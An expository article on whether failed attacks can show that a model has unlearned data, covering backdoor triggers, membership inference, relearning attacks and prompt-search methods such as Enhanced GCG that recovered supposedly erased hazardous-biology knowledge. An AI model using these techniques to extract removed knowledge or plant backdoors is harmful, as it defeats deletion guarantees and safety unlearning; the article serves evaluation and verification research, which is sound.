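# Can Failed Attacks Show That a Model Has Unlearned Its Data?

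## How can anyone tell whether a model has unlearned its data?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from an existing model. This might be needed because a customer withdraws permission to use her records, a hospital discovers that some of the diagnoses it trained on were wrong, or a publisher objects to the use of its books. The company can delete the files from its servers in minutes, but that does not change the model.

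A training algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, so that the model's predictions fit the training examples better. All the examples affect the same parameters, so their effects are mixed together, and they remain after training even if the original files are deleted. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a database, where an administrator can look up an entry and erase it, which nobody can do with a training example in a model's parameters. Erasing the stored copy is therefore not enough, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Machine Unlearning*, because an attacker can still extract information about a person from the trained model. Much of the early research responded to the right to erasure in Article 17 of the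 EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets individuals demand, with some exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Whether that right covers trained models remains an open question.

The forget set is the group of training examples whose influence the provider has to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The usual standard of comparison is the retrained reference model, a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot have influenced this model's parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare probabilities over many runs rather than one model with another.

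Retraining a large model is expensive, and Bogen and colleagues point out that many thousands of people might each ask for it. Exact unlearning tries to lower that cost while keeping the guarantee that retraining provides. In the best-known scheme, called SISA, the provider splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which means retraining on about a tenth of the data if there are ten equal shards. Using more shards reduces the retraining further, but accuracy tends to fall because each model has less data to learn from.

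Approximate unlearning edits the finished model until it resembles a retrained one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes several methods. One runs training in reverse on the forget set, which raises the model's error on those examples. Another continues training with wrong labels attached to the forget set. Others estimate how far the forget set moved the parameters and try to subtract that shift. These methods take far less computation because they skip retraining, which is also why they most need checking.

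### What "complete" can mean

A provider that declares unlearning complete could mean any of three things. It could mean that the forget set has no causal influence on the model, so the parameters are what training without those examples would have produced. It could mean that nobody can find evidence in the model that it was trained on the forget set. Or it could mean that nobody can recover the content, because the model no longer has the knowledge or abilities that the forget set conveyed. In quite ordinary cases, some of these claims are true and others are false.

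Suppose a company trains a language model on its customer files and an archive of local newspapers. One file states that a customer, Ruth Hale, owns a bakery in Leeds and is allergic to penicillin. The newspapers have written about the bakery several times, but the allergy appears only in the file. Hale asks for removal, and the company retrains the model from scratch without her file, so the file has no influence on the new model. The model will still name her as the bakery's owner, because the newspapers are in the retain set, but its answers about the allergy will be no better than guesses. The company has done what Hale asked if she wanted her file out of the model, but not if she wanted the model to contain no information about her.

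Now suppose the company keeps the old model and trains it further until it answers every question about Hale with nonsense. The knowledge is gone, or at least ordinary questions no longer retrieve it. But the model now differs from the retrained one, which would have named the bakery's owner. Someone who notices that the altered model fails on Hale but not on other Leeds shopkeepers has good reason to suspect that it was once trained on her data.

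The company might also do nothing. On the question of the bakery this could be very hard to catch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a measure called the memorization score, which they take from earlier work by Feldman: the probability that a model trained with an example gives the example's answer, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If 97 in 100 models trained with Hale's file named the baker correctly, and 95 in 100 trained without it did so, the score would be 0.02. An outsider with a single model to question has little hope of seeing a difference of that size, so the file would have an influence and leave no sign that anyone could detect. For the allergy the score might be 0.9, and there the influence would be plain. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is not: the high scores in published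 work belong to atypical examples, such as a picture of a cat with the label "chair".)

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field uses "unlearning" for two different problems. They propose "untraining" for matching a model trained without the forget set, and would reserve "unlearning" for matching a model trained without any example of the concept or behaviour that the forget set represents. They cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms built for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples, because the model retained the corruption from the examples nobody had found. Tests can have the same limitation, since a check for traces of the forget set may find none even though the model still knows the subject from other documents.

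*Position* (2026), by contrast, argues that researchers on language models overuse the term "machine unlearning" and reserves it for equivalence to retraining without the forget set. The paper accepts that if the forget set helped to produce a useful ability, and a retrained model would lack that ability, then a properly unlearned model must lack it too. A method designed to preserve the ability may be worth having, but it is suppression or editing. Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. Their example shows that the first does not guarantee the second, since a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman, retrain, and still have a model that can draw something that looks like him.

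Papers on unlearning do not yet use its terms consistently. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives retraining on the remaining data as the ideal, but in the same passage it takes the forget set to be the model's knowledge about a named entity. For Ruth Hale, removing her file and removing the model's knowledge about her are different requests, and retraining without her file satisfies only the first.

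### Attacks as checks

Most of the tests now in use began as attacks that security researchers devised to corrupt models or spy on their training data. If an attack works only on a model influenced by certain data, its success after unlearning suggests that some of that influence remains.

A backdoor is an association planted in the training data. Someone adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some images and labels them all with one chosen class. A model trained on these images learns to predict that class whenever the square appears, while still classifying ordinary images normally. The verifier puts the altered images in the forget set and, after the unlearning, shows the model the square again.

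In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, so in the simplest version the attacker labels an example a member if the model's error on it is below some threshold. In more elaborate versions, the attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which examples were in the shadow models' training data, and can use them to learn how a model's behaviour differs between members and non-members.

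Tests with altered inputs check whether an unlearned model still gives its old answer to a slightly changed image from the forget set, even if it no longer does so for the original. The tester makes small, deliberate changes to the image and looks for a version that brings the old answer back. Finding one suggests that the model has residual knowledge, which is information from the forget set that someone can still recover after unlearning. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) studies this residual knowledge.

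The natural way to test a language model is to try to extract the removed content with prompts. The tester can ask about the content, rephrase the question, or supply the start of a passage and see whether the model completes it. A tester with access to the model's internals can also adjust the numerical codes that represent the words of a prompt. This technique has recovered supposedly erased knowledge.

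In a relearning attack, the tester trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how quickly the removed content comes back. Fast recovery suggests that much of it was still in the model. Researchers usually count how many passes through the data the model needs before its error on the forget set drops to a chosen level, and they treat a higher count as a sign of better forgetting.

### Who is checking, and what they conclude

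The same attack can serve two different purposes. In *How secure is forgetting?*, Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues distinguish studies that use attacks to measure a new unlearning algorithm from studies that use them to check whether a company has honoured a deletion request. The person measuring an algorithm is usually its inventor, who has the model before and after unlearning, knows exactly what is in the forget set, can read every parameter, and can also train the reference model if the problem is small enough. One group whose work they review used this access to show that a membership inference attack succeeded about as often on its unlearned model as on a retrained one. The comparison is needed because an attack may sometimes succeed on the retrained model too.

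An outsider has much less information. Xue and colleagues describe three roles: the data owner, the model provider, and an auditor, who may be the owner or a third party. The owner or auditor verifies the unlearning, but often can only query the model and read its replies. The provider controls everything else and may be dishonest. It might ignore the unlearning request and claim to have complied, or run several checks and publish the one that came out well. It can choose among results because different checks can give different results. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one criterion for successful unlearning and failed another.

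Even when a provider honestly unlearns data, it is hard for an outsider to confirm. As Xu and colleagues explain, removing a few examples from a very large training set barely changes the model, and its predictions on those examples may stay correct because other people supplied similar ones. A right answer about the bakery in Leeds therefore does not show that the company kept Hale's file. Backdoors appeal to a suspicious customer partly for this reason. If she plants a trigger that nobody else would use, no other customer's data should teach the model to respond to it.

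Researchers in both settings have drawn a strong conclusion from failed attacks. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) states it most clearly, under the heading "Proof of Unlearning". It says that if the data shows no membership in the model after unlearning, or if nobody can detect the backdoors planted in the data, it is logical to conclude that the data "has been effectively removed from the model with high probability". The survey cites a selection of studies that rely on these tests as proof of unlearning, seven using membership inference and six using backdoors. It also notes that a successful attack can be used to show that an unlearning procedure was insufficient. Shafi K.P. and colleagues make the same inference for backdoors: if the trigger no longer has an effect, the unlearning succeeded, and if it still does, the provider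 did not remove the data.

Some surveys are less confident. Xue and colleagues rate tests with backdoors and altered inputs as indicative evidence, but not definitive assurance. Xu and colleagues seem undecided. Their text says that some attacks can verify unlearning directly and effectively, but their table of methods lists "inadequate verification capability" as the limitation of attack-based checks. Liu and colleagues themselves report, a few pages after their conclusion, that membership inference works less well as a proof for large models.

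Their phrase also includes no figure for "high probability" and no requirement for how strong the failed attack must be. They don't specify which kind of removal they mean either, and whether Ruth Hale's data counts as removed would depend on that. A trigger hidden in her file could stop working, and a membership test on the file could come back negative, while the model still gave her name to anyone who asked about the bakery.

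## When does a successful attack show that unlearning was insufficient?

A provider who says that nobody can recover the content of the forget set is making a claim about every attack anyone might try. One attack that recovers the content refutes the claim, however many others have failed. A failed attack is weaker evidence because an untried attack might still succeed. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast for tests of memorization. If a test finds that an unlearned model has still memorized a training example, they would conclude that the unlearning failed, but they would conclude nothing from a negative result.

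A correct answer is weak evidence that unlearning was insufficient until the tester knows where the answer came from. The model may have learned it from the retain set, or the attack itself may have supplied it.

### Running the same attack on a retrained model

The main safeguard is to run the same attack, with the same settings, on the retrained reference model as a control. Any success there has a source other than the forget set, so only success beyond that level is evidence that the forget set still influences the unlearned model. In Ruth Hale's case, a correct answer about her bakery would not be evidence against the company, because a retrained model gives it too, but reliably correct answers about her allergy would be good evidence.

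A model that never saw the forget set can still label much of it correctly. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compares classifiers on a forget set with low memorization scores, which means a model can get most of the examples right without training on them. The original classifier labelled all of them correctly, and one retrained without them still got 73.6% right, so a correct label alone doesn't show that a model has retained the data. One unlearning method, which runs training in reverse, left accuracy at 92.9%, give or take about 10 points. The 19-point gap over the retrained model is evidence against that method, but the margin is so wide that it would take more runs to be sure of the gap's size.

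Language models can reproduce text that they never saw in that exact form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for 50-token passages that a model would finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, reports that many of the memorized texts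 were software licences and similar boilerplate.

A company could therefore retrain its model without a passage, as promised, and the model could still fail a completion test on it. That is a failure of unlearning only if the forget set was supposed to include near-copies of the passage.

For today's large language models, testers usually have no retrained model to compare with. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes retraining at that scale as computationally infeasible and says that evaluations rely on substitutes. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes one such substitute. The researchers write synthetic examples that the model does not know and divide them into a forget set and a retain set. They then fine-tune one copy of the model (train it a little further on a small dataset) on both sets and another copy on the retain set alone. The second copy stands in for the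 retrained model. This control is workable only for material that a model learned in a short burst of training at the end, which may be easier to remove than what it learned earlier, as one of the experiments below suggests.

### When the attack supplies the answer

An unlearned model trained on the forget set again will eventually learn it, but so would a model that had never seen it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning tests therefore lack a baseline. If the content returns after some number of training steps, the tester cannot tell whether the model still had it or learned it afresh. A model retrained without the forget set provides the baseline, where one exists. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies the same relearning attack to unlearned models and to models trained on filtered data,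 and compares how they relearn. The evidence that unlearning was insufficient is then how much faster the unlearned model recovers the content than the baseline model learns it.

Another remedy is to keep the forget set out of the attack. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

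But even the retain set can teach a language model something about the forget set. Feng and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, and Phi-1.5, a small language model that could not have known the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on other questions from the benchmark rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations, regularities in the questions that help a model guess. Their version of TOFU has ten questions per author, so if they split the questions at random, the same authors would appear in both the training and test questions, which could explain part of the gain. Under either explanation, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could have wrongly reported hidden knowledge.

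Prompts can carry information too. An attack called Enhanced GCG searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before a question, makes a model more likely to answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues found such a string using fewer than ten example questions, and with it an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio, a set of just under 1,300 four-choice questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues calculated that the string could in principle hold enough information to produce that score. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the whole string about 1,500.

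The string has enough room for the answers, but this does not show that it contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so the other answers could have entered only indirectly, perhaps through the original model, whose internal states guide the search. To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it overfitted, found a string for this copy using seven questions, and then gave the string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as a sign that prompts can inject knowledge. But 39.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the ordinary model already contained some of the knowledge, and the string may have helped to draw it out. Repeating the test with a string found on a model that had never been trained on the answers would help to separate these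 explanations.

The same attack reached 53.9% accuracy when the researchers looked at which letter the model preferred, but 26.3% when they checked the text it wrote. Success at choosing letters is therefore weak evidence that anyone could get a usable explanation out of the model. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, agrees that multiple-choice accuracy gives a narrow view, but warns that it often errs in the opposite direction, making unlearning look more successful than it was.

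### Testing on facts that the attacker does not have

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers it is tested on. They take facts that the unlearning should have removed, chosen so that none helps in guessing another, and split them at random into two parts. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on one part and tests it on the other. If the information is gone, this training cannot restore the held-out answers, because the training data doesn't contain them. But if the unlearning method only stopped the model from giving answers of this kind, training it to give some of them may lead it to give the rest.

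They define removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, the information is gone if and only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date and the date in the training documents had been 1949 instead, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, so they use accuracy on the held-out facts to indicate it.

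Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four collections of multiple-choice questions:

- years of major events in the twentieth century;
- exam questions from unrelated subject areas;
- questions from WMDP on biological and cyber hazards, which the researchers cut from 3,260 to 785 to remove overlaps;
- randomly generated birth years for randomly generated names.

In each run, the attacker trained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The researchers tried three unlearning methods, each tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. The first reverses training on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, the second (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful prompts, and the third trains the model on wrong answers.

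They measure the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For the first three collections, which Llama had learned in pretraining (its long initial training on general text), the rate was at least 88% with every method. That is far more than guessing would give. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still have a rate of about 31% from guessing.

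The results were different for the birth years, which Llama could not have learned before the researchers fine-tuned it on them. After unlearning, the attack still recovered most of them from the RMU model, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind.

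The birth years are also the only collection with a direct control. The researchers ran the attack on a Llama model that had never learned them, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. No version of Llama without the historical dates or the exam knowledge was available, so for the other three collections, the only evidence that the facts are independent is how the researchers chose the questions. Only a great deal of leakage between questions could restore accuracy almost to its original level, so I(U(θ); Y) was very probably well above zero, though the exact figure of 88% is less certain.

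Such a test can easily go wrong, as it did in an early version of the paper. A few names in the birthday collection appeared twice with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the birth years for the two methods that now score below 35%.

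Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack recovers information known to be present. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then ran unlearning on the second half alone, so the birth years must still have been in the first half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

Later studies have used similar designs. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trained unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten items, and in the worst case accuracy on the others rose from zero to more than 60%. The two groups did not overlap, but learning some items could still have helped with others. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, required answers that were harder to guess. They trained unlearned models on questions about the names of some fictitious authors, and the models then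 produced the full names of others, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Skills are harder to test in this way, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because nobody can easily divide the ability to write code into independent facts.

### False alarms in claims about training data

A customer outside the company can neither see the training data nor retrain the model. If a membership inference attack indicates that her file is still in the model, she needs to know how often the attack would give the same result for a model trained without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can put a limit on this false positive rate for large commercial models. They consider an author trying to convince a judge that a company trained on her book, but a customer disputing a deletion has the same problem. Everyone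 agrees that the original model trained on the customer's file, but she has no model trained without it for comparison.

Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate by running the attack on other documents, usually ones published after the company finished collecting its data. These documents mention newer events, so a model may respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to membership. Even without that difference, results on other documents don't establish the rate for Hale's file. Suppose half of all models trained without her file would happen to predict it well, and no model predicts the comparison documents well. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for her file is 50%.

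An author could instead compare the published text with a version she could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, and that Leo Osborne was as likely as Harry Potter. A company then trains a model on web pages that contain no text from the books. The model will still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web pages include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the company had used the books.

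One sound method uses a random string. Before the company collects a document, its owner picks one of N strings uniformly at random and hides it in the document where no human reader will notice it. Later she ranks all N strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the document, and the string influenced nothing else in the training data, her string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the probability that it lands in the top k is at most k/N, or 1% for the top 10 of 1,000. She can calculate this without retraining a model. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, allows a similar calculation.

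Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof if the model produces a long, unpredictable passage in response to a short prompt. The false positive rate is then roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is tiny for a long passage. Requiring unpredictable text excludes counting sequences and standard licences. But the retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues qualify this proof, because a model can also learn a distinctive passage from a near-copy in someone else's document.

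Membership inference can still be sound in the laboratory, where researchers can train as many models as they need with and without the forget set. Outside the laboratory, even a known false positive rate can cause problems. If the rate is 1% and 10,000 customers each test a properly deleted file, about 100 will wrongly accuse the company of failing to delete it.

### Which verdict the results justify

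An attack can also distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one without recovering anything the model used to know. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* reports that an unlearning method that trains on random labels lowered accuracy on the forget set to 36.2%, compared with 73.6% for the retrained model. Like the nonsense answers about Hale, accuracy this low can reveal which data was in the forget set.

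The table applies this to the three meanings of complete unlearning. The attack consists of four-choice questions about the forget set, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The percentages in the table are invented and stand for averages over many runs.

| Original | Unlearned | Retrained | No influence from the forget set | No evidence of training on it | No recoverable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
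| 90% | 70% | 26% | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | No verdict | No verdict | Insufficient, unless the attack supplied the answers |
| 90% | 26% | 70% | Insufficient | Insufficient | No verdict |
| 90% | 26% | 26% | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| 90% | 70% | Unknown | No verdict | No verdict | Insufficient, unless the attack supplied the answers |

When the unlearned model scores 70% and the retrained one 26%, neither the retain set nor the attack can explain the difference, since the retrained model had both. If both models score 70%, the result doesn't count against a provider who promised only to remove the files. It does show that a provider who promised to remove the knowledge has failed, provided that the same attack fails on a model that never knew the subject. A score far below 25% would also be a bad sign for that provider, because a model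 can avoid the right answers so consistently only if it still has the information to identify them.

Deeb and Roger's results for knowledge from pretraining belong in the last row. They support the conclusion that Llama still had most of the information, but they don't show whether a Llama trained without some particular set of documents would also have had it.

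## What does a failed attack show?

When an attack does no better on an unlearned model than on a retrained one, the result applies only to that attack. The provider may want to report that the unlearning worked, which is usually a much broader claim. Several surveys support the provider's reading, including *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), which treats a backdoor that no longer works as a sign of successful unlearning.

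Suppose the company tells Ruth Hale that nobody can recover her allergy from its new model. One successful attack would refute this, but the company can't prove it by trying a list of known attacks, because the claim also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Too many attacks to try

Computer scientists met the same problem when checking hardware and programs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Engineers could test only a tiny sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

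A language model accepts far more inputs than the multiplier did. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, while the multiplier had about 10¹⁶ possible pairs of numbers. A tester who can also retrain the model has even more attacks to choose from.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. Someone can test a small set of inputs completely, and a test is always conclusive for the inputs it includes. For example, a verifier can show a classifier all 500 pictures in a forget set and establish that it now mislabels every one, but she can't test every slightly altered version of those pictures.

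Dijkstra's solution was to reason about how the mechanism is built instead of treating it as a black box. For unlearning, that means examining how the provider produced the model. If the company retrained without Hale's file, the file has no influence on the new model, whatever attacks anyone invents. For some approximate methods, researchers can prove that a whole class of attacks must fail. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) lists theoretical guarantees of this kind separately from attack-based evaluations.

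Security engineers have a further difficulty, because they want protection to last. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that we can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A system that nobody has broken into may be secure, or the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes the claim that a thief will guess it one day.

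He complains mainly about that second person. When experts say that a system is insecure without some particular defence, no observation can prove them wrong, so the list of recommended defences only grows. Critics of unlearning can make the same kind of claim. If a critic maintains that Hale's data must still be somewhere in the model, and responds to every failed attack by saying that a better one would succeed, no experiment can refute her.

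Herley recommends stating what would show a claim to be false. The company could claim that an outsider who sends up to 1,000 prompts and sees only the replies will do no better at finding Hale's allergy than with a retrained model. An attack that did better within those limits would refute the claim, and failed attacks within them can support it.

### How much one failure counts

A failed attack is evidence, though perhaps weak, that the model hasn't retained the data. If a successful attack would make retention more likely, a failed one must make it less likely. How much less likely depends on the attack's power, which is the probability that it detects retained data, and on its false positive rate.

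Suppose a verifier thinks the company is equally likely to have retained Hale's data or removed it, and her attack has a false positive rate of 5%. In 2,000 such cases, we would expect the data to be retained in 1,000 and removed in 1,000. An attack with power 0.95 would fail in 50 of the cases where the data was retained and 950 of those where it was removed, so a failure lowers the probability of retention from 50% to 50/1,000, or 5%. An attack with power 0.20 would fail in 800 of the cases where the data was retained and again in 950 of the others, so a failure lowers the probability only to 800/1,750, or about 46%.

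In general, if the probability of retention before the attack is q, the power is w and the false positive rate is f, the probability after a failure is

q(1 − w) / [q(1 − w) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

The starting probability also matters. If the verifier had good reason to distrust the company and started at 90%, she would still be at 32% after the stronger attack failed.

The weaker attack is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. It succeeds on 200 of the models that retained the data and on 50 of those that didn't, so a success raises the probability of retention from 50% to 80%. The stronger attack raises it to 95% when it succeeds and lowers it to 5% when it fails. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success when an attack often misses retained data, but it can be as strong when the attack rarely does. Dijkstra's point still holds, because even a very low probability of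 retention doesn't prove that every attack will fail.

Everyday reasoning from silence works the same way. Someone in Leeds might say that Hale's bakery can't have closed, because she would have heard about it. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the concept of epistemic coverage to examine when such reasoning is reliable. A person has good coverage of a subject if, for most claims about it, her source gives her evidence for the claim when it is true and only then. Someone who reads the local newspapers every day may have good coverage of bakery closures, but not if she reads only the football pages.

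### Could the attack have succeeded?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around a similar requirement. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) holds that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if it found no error but very probably would have if there had been one. Mayo calls such a test severe. In unlearning, the error is retained data. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method had little or no chance of finding a flaw.

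Severity doesn't depend on how probable the claim was before the test. Hale may know the company's engineers and trust them completely, which makes it probable that they removed her data. But if the only attack they ran had a 5% chance of detecting the data if it was still there, their claim is still poorly tested.

Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to removal. *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (Li et al., 2024) lists several defences against membership inference, including publishing only the model's chosen label and "temperature scaling", which rescales its confidence scores. A company can do either without changing what the model learned. An attack that depends on the original scores may then fail whether or not the company has removed the data, so its failure is hardly evidence of removal.

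Designers of encryption schemes have made a similar mistake. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 studies of schemes that derive encryption keys from biological sources. In several cases, the designers cited randomness tests as evidence that their scheme was strong. Passing such a test shows that the output looks random, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce it. The audit examined 24 security claims and found 14 unsupported and the other 10 only partially supported.

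An attack can stop being a good test of an unlearning method while researchers develop the method. If they adjust the method until the attack fails, they have all but guaranteed the result they report as evidence. Mayo describes an extreme case from medicine. More than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that relied on a model for predicting how tumours would respond to chemotherapy. A whistleblower had complained that the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

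A provider that runs twenty attacks and publishes only the failures has a similar problem. Mayo (2025) warns in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* that cherry-picking and multiple testing can make erroneous findings frequent. To judge the published failures, a reader needs to know about all twenty attacks.

Severity also depends on how badly an attack failed. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* discusses a formal definition in which a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Power, by contrast, depends on a threshold that the tester sets in advance.

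For example, suppose an attack consists of 100 four-choice questions and succeeds if the model gets at least 33 right. A model that only guesses will reach 33 less than 5% of the time. A model that retains enough to have a 35% chance on each question will reach 33 about 70% of the time, so the attack's power against such a model is about 0.70. The attack fails whether the model scores 32 or 24, but a score of 24 is much stronger evidence against that level of retention, because a model with a 35% chance on each question would score more than 24 about 99% of the time and more than 32 only about 70% of the time. A report that gives only the attack's failure, without the score, omits this difference.

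### What more failures add

When one weak attack provides little evidence, a verifier can run more. Two attacks are independent in the sense needed here if, once we know whether the model retained the data, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. If independent attacks each have power 0.20 and a 5% false positive rate, each failure multiplies the odds of retention by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Ten failures multiply the odds by (0.80/0.95)^10, or about 0.18, so the probability of retention falls from 50% to about 15%.

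If the ten attacks share a weakness that makes them all give the same result on any given model, nine of them add no evidence. The table gives the probability that the model still retains the data, given that every attack has failed.

| Attacks that failed | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One with power 0.95 | 5% | 32% |
| One with power 0.20 | 46% | 88% |
| Ten independent, each with power 0.20 | 15% | 62% |
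| Ten with power 0.20 that always agree | 46% | 88% |

Real attacks will usually fall somewhere between the last two rows. Suppose that data left in a model after unlearning has a 60% chance of being in a form that none of the available attacks can detect. Even if those attacks always detect everything else and never raise a false alarm, their failure lowers the probability of retention only from 50% to 37.5%, because 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375. The failure of a hundred more attacks that can't detect data in that form either would not lower it further. A fairly weak attack that can detect such data would be more useful.

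*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can have low accuracy on the forget set and resist membership inference based on its output scores, while much of the information remains recoverable from its representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The paper calls these failures "structured rather than random". Both tests use only the model's outputs, so they can easily miss the same remaining information.

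Many studies can share the same flaw, as happened in research on hormone replacement therapy. For years, observational studies found that women who took the therapy after menopause had less heart disease. As Mayo recounts, these women were also healthier, better educated and less obese than women who didn't take it, and the studies were unlikely to detect the resulting bias. Repeating the studies reproduced both the bias and the apparent benefit. A large randomized trial later found that the therapy increased the risk of heart disease.

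Repeating a single attack can still put an upper limit on how often that attack succeeds. Suppose it has the same unknown probability p of success on every trial, the trials are independent, and all 300 fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% if p is 1% and smaller if p is higher. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

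The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If a model always gives its most likely answer, asking it the same question 300 times counts as only one trial. If a verifier draws 300 prompts at random from a list of a million, the bound covers the share of prompts on that list that would work on this model. It doesn't cover prompts from elsewhere, or other models produced by the same unlearning method.

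It also doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker who searches for a good prompt instead of drawing one at random. Almost no random string of 100 tokens would raise a model's score on questions about hazardous biology, yet Enhanced GCG found strings that did. A 1% success rate may still be too high. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will almost certainly succeed at least once. The verifier would need about three million trials without a success to lower the bound to one in a million.

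### Trying the attack where the data is known to remain

All of these calculations require an estimate of the attack's power, and the only way to get one is to run the attack on models that certainly retain the data. Mayo illustrates the principle by weighing herself. Before a trip, she uses three scales and checks that each shows three more pounds when she holds three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show a gain of at least four pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if all three scales were accurate for the known weights but wrong about hers.

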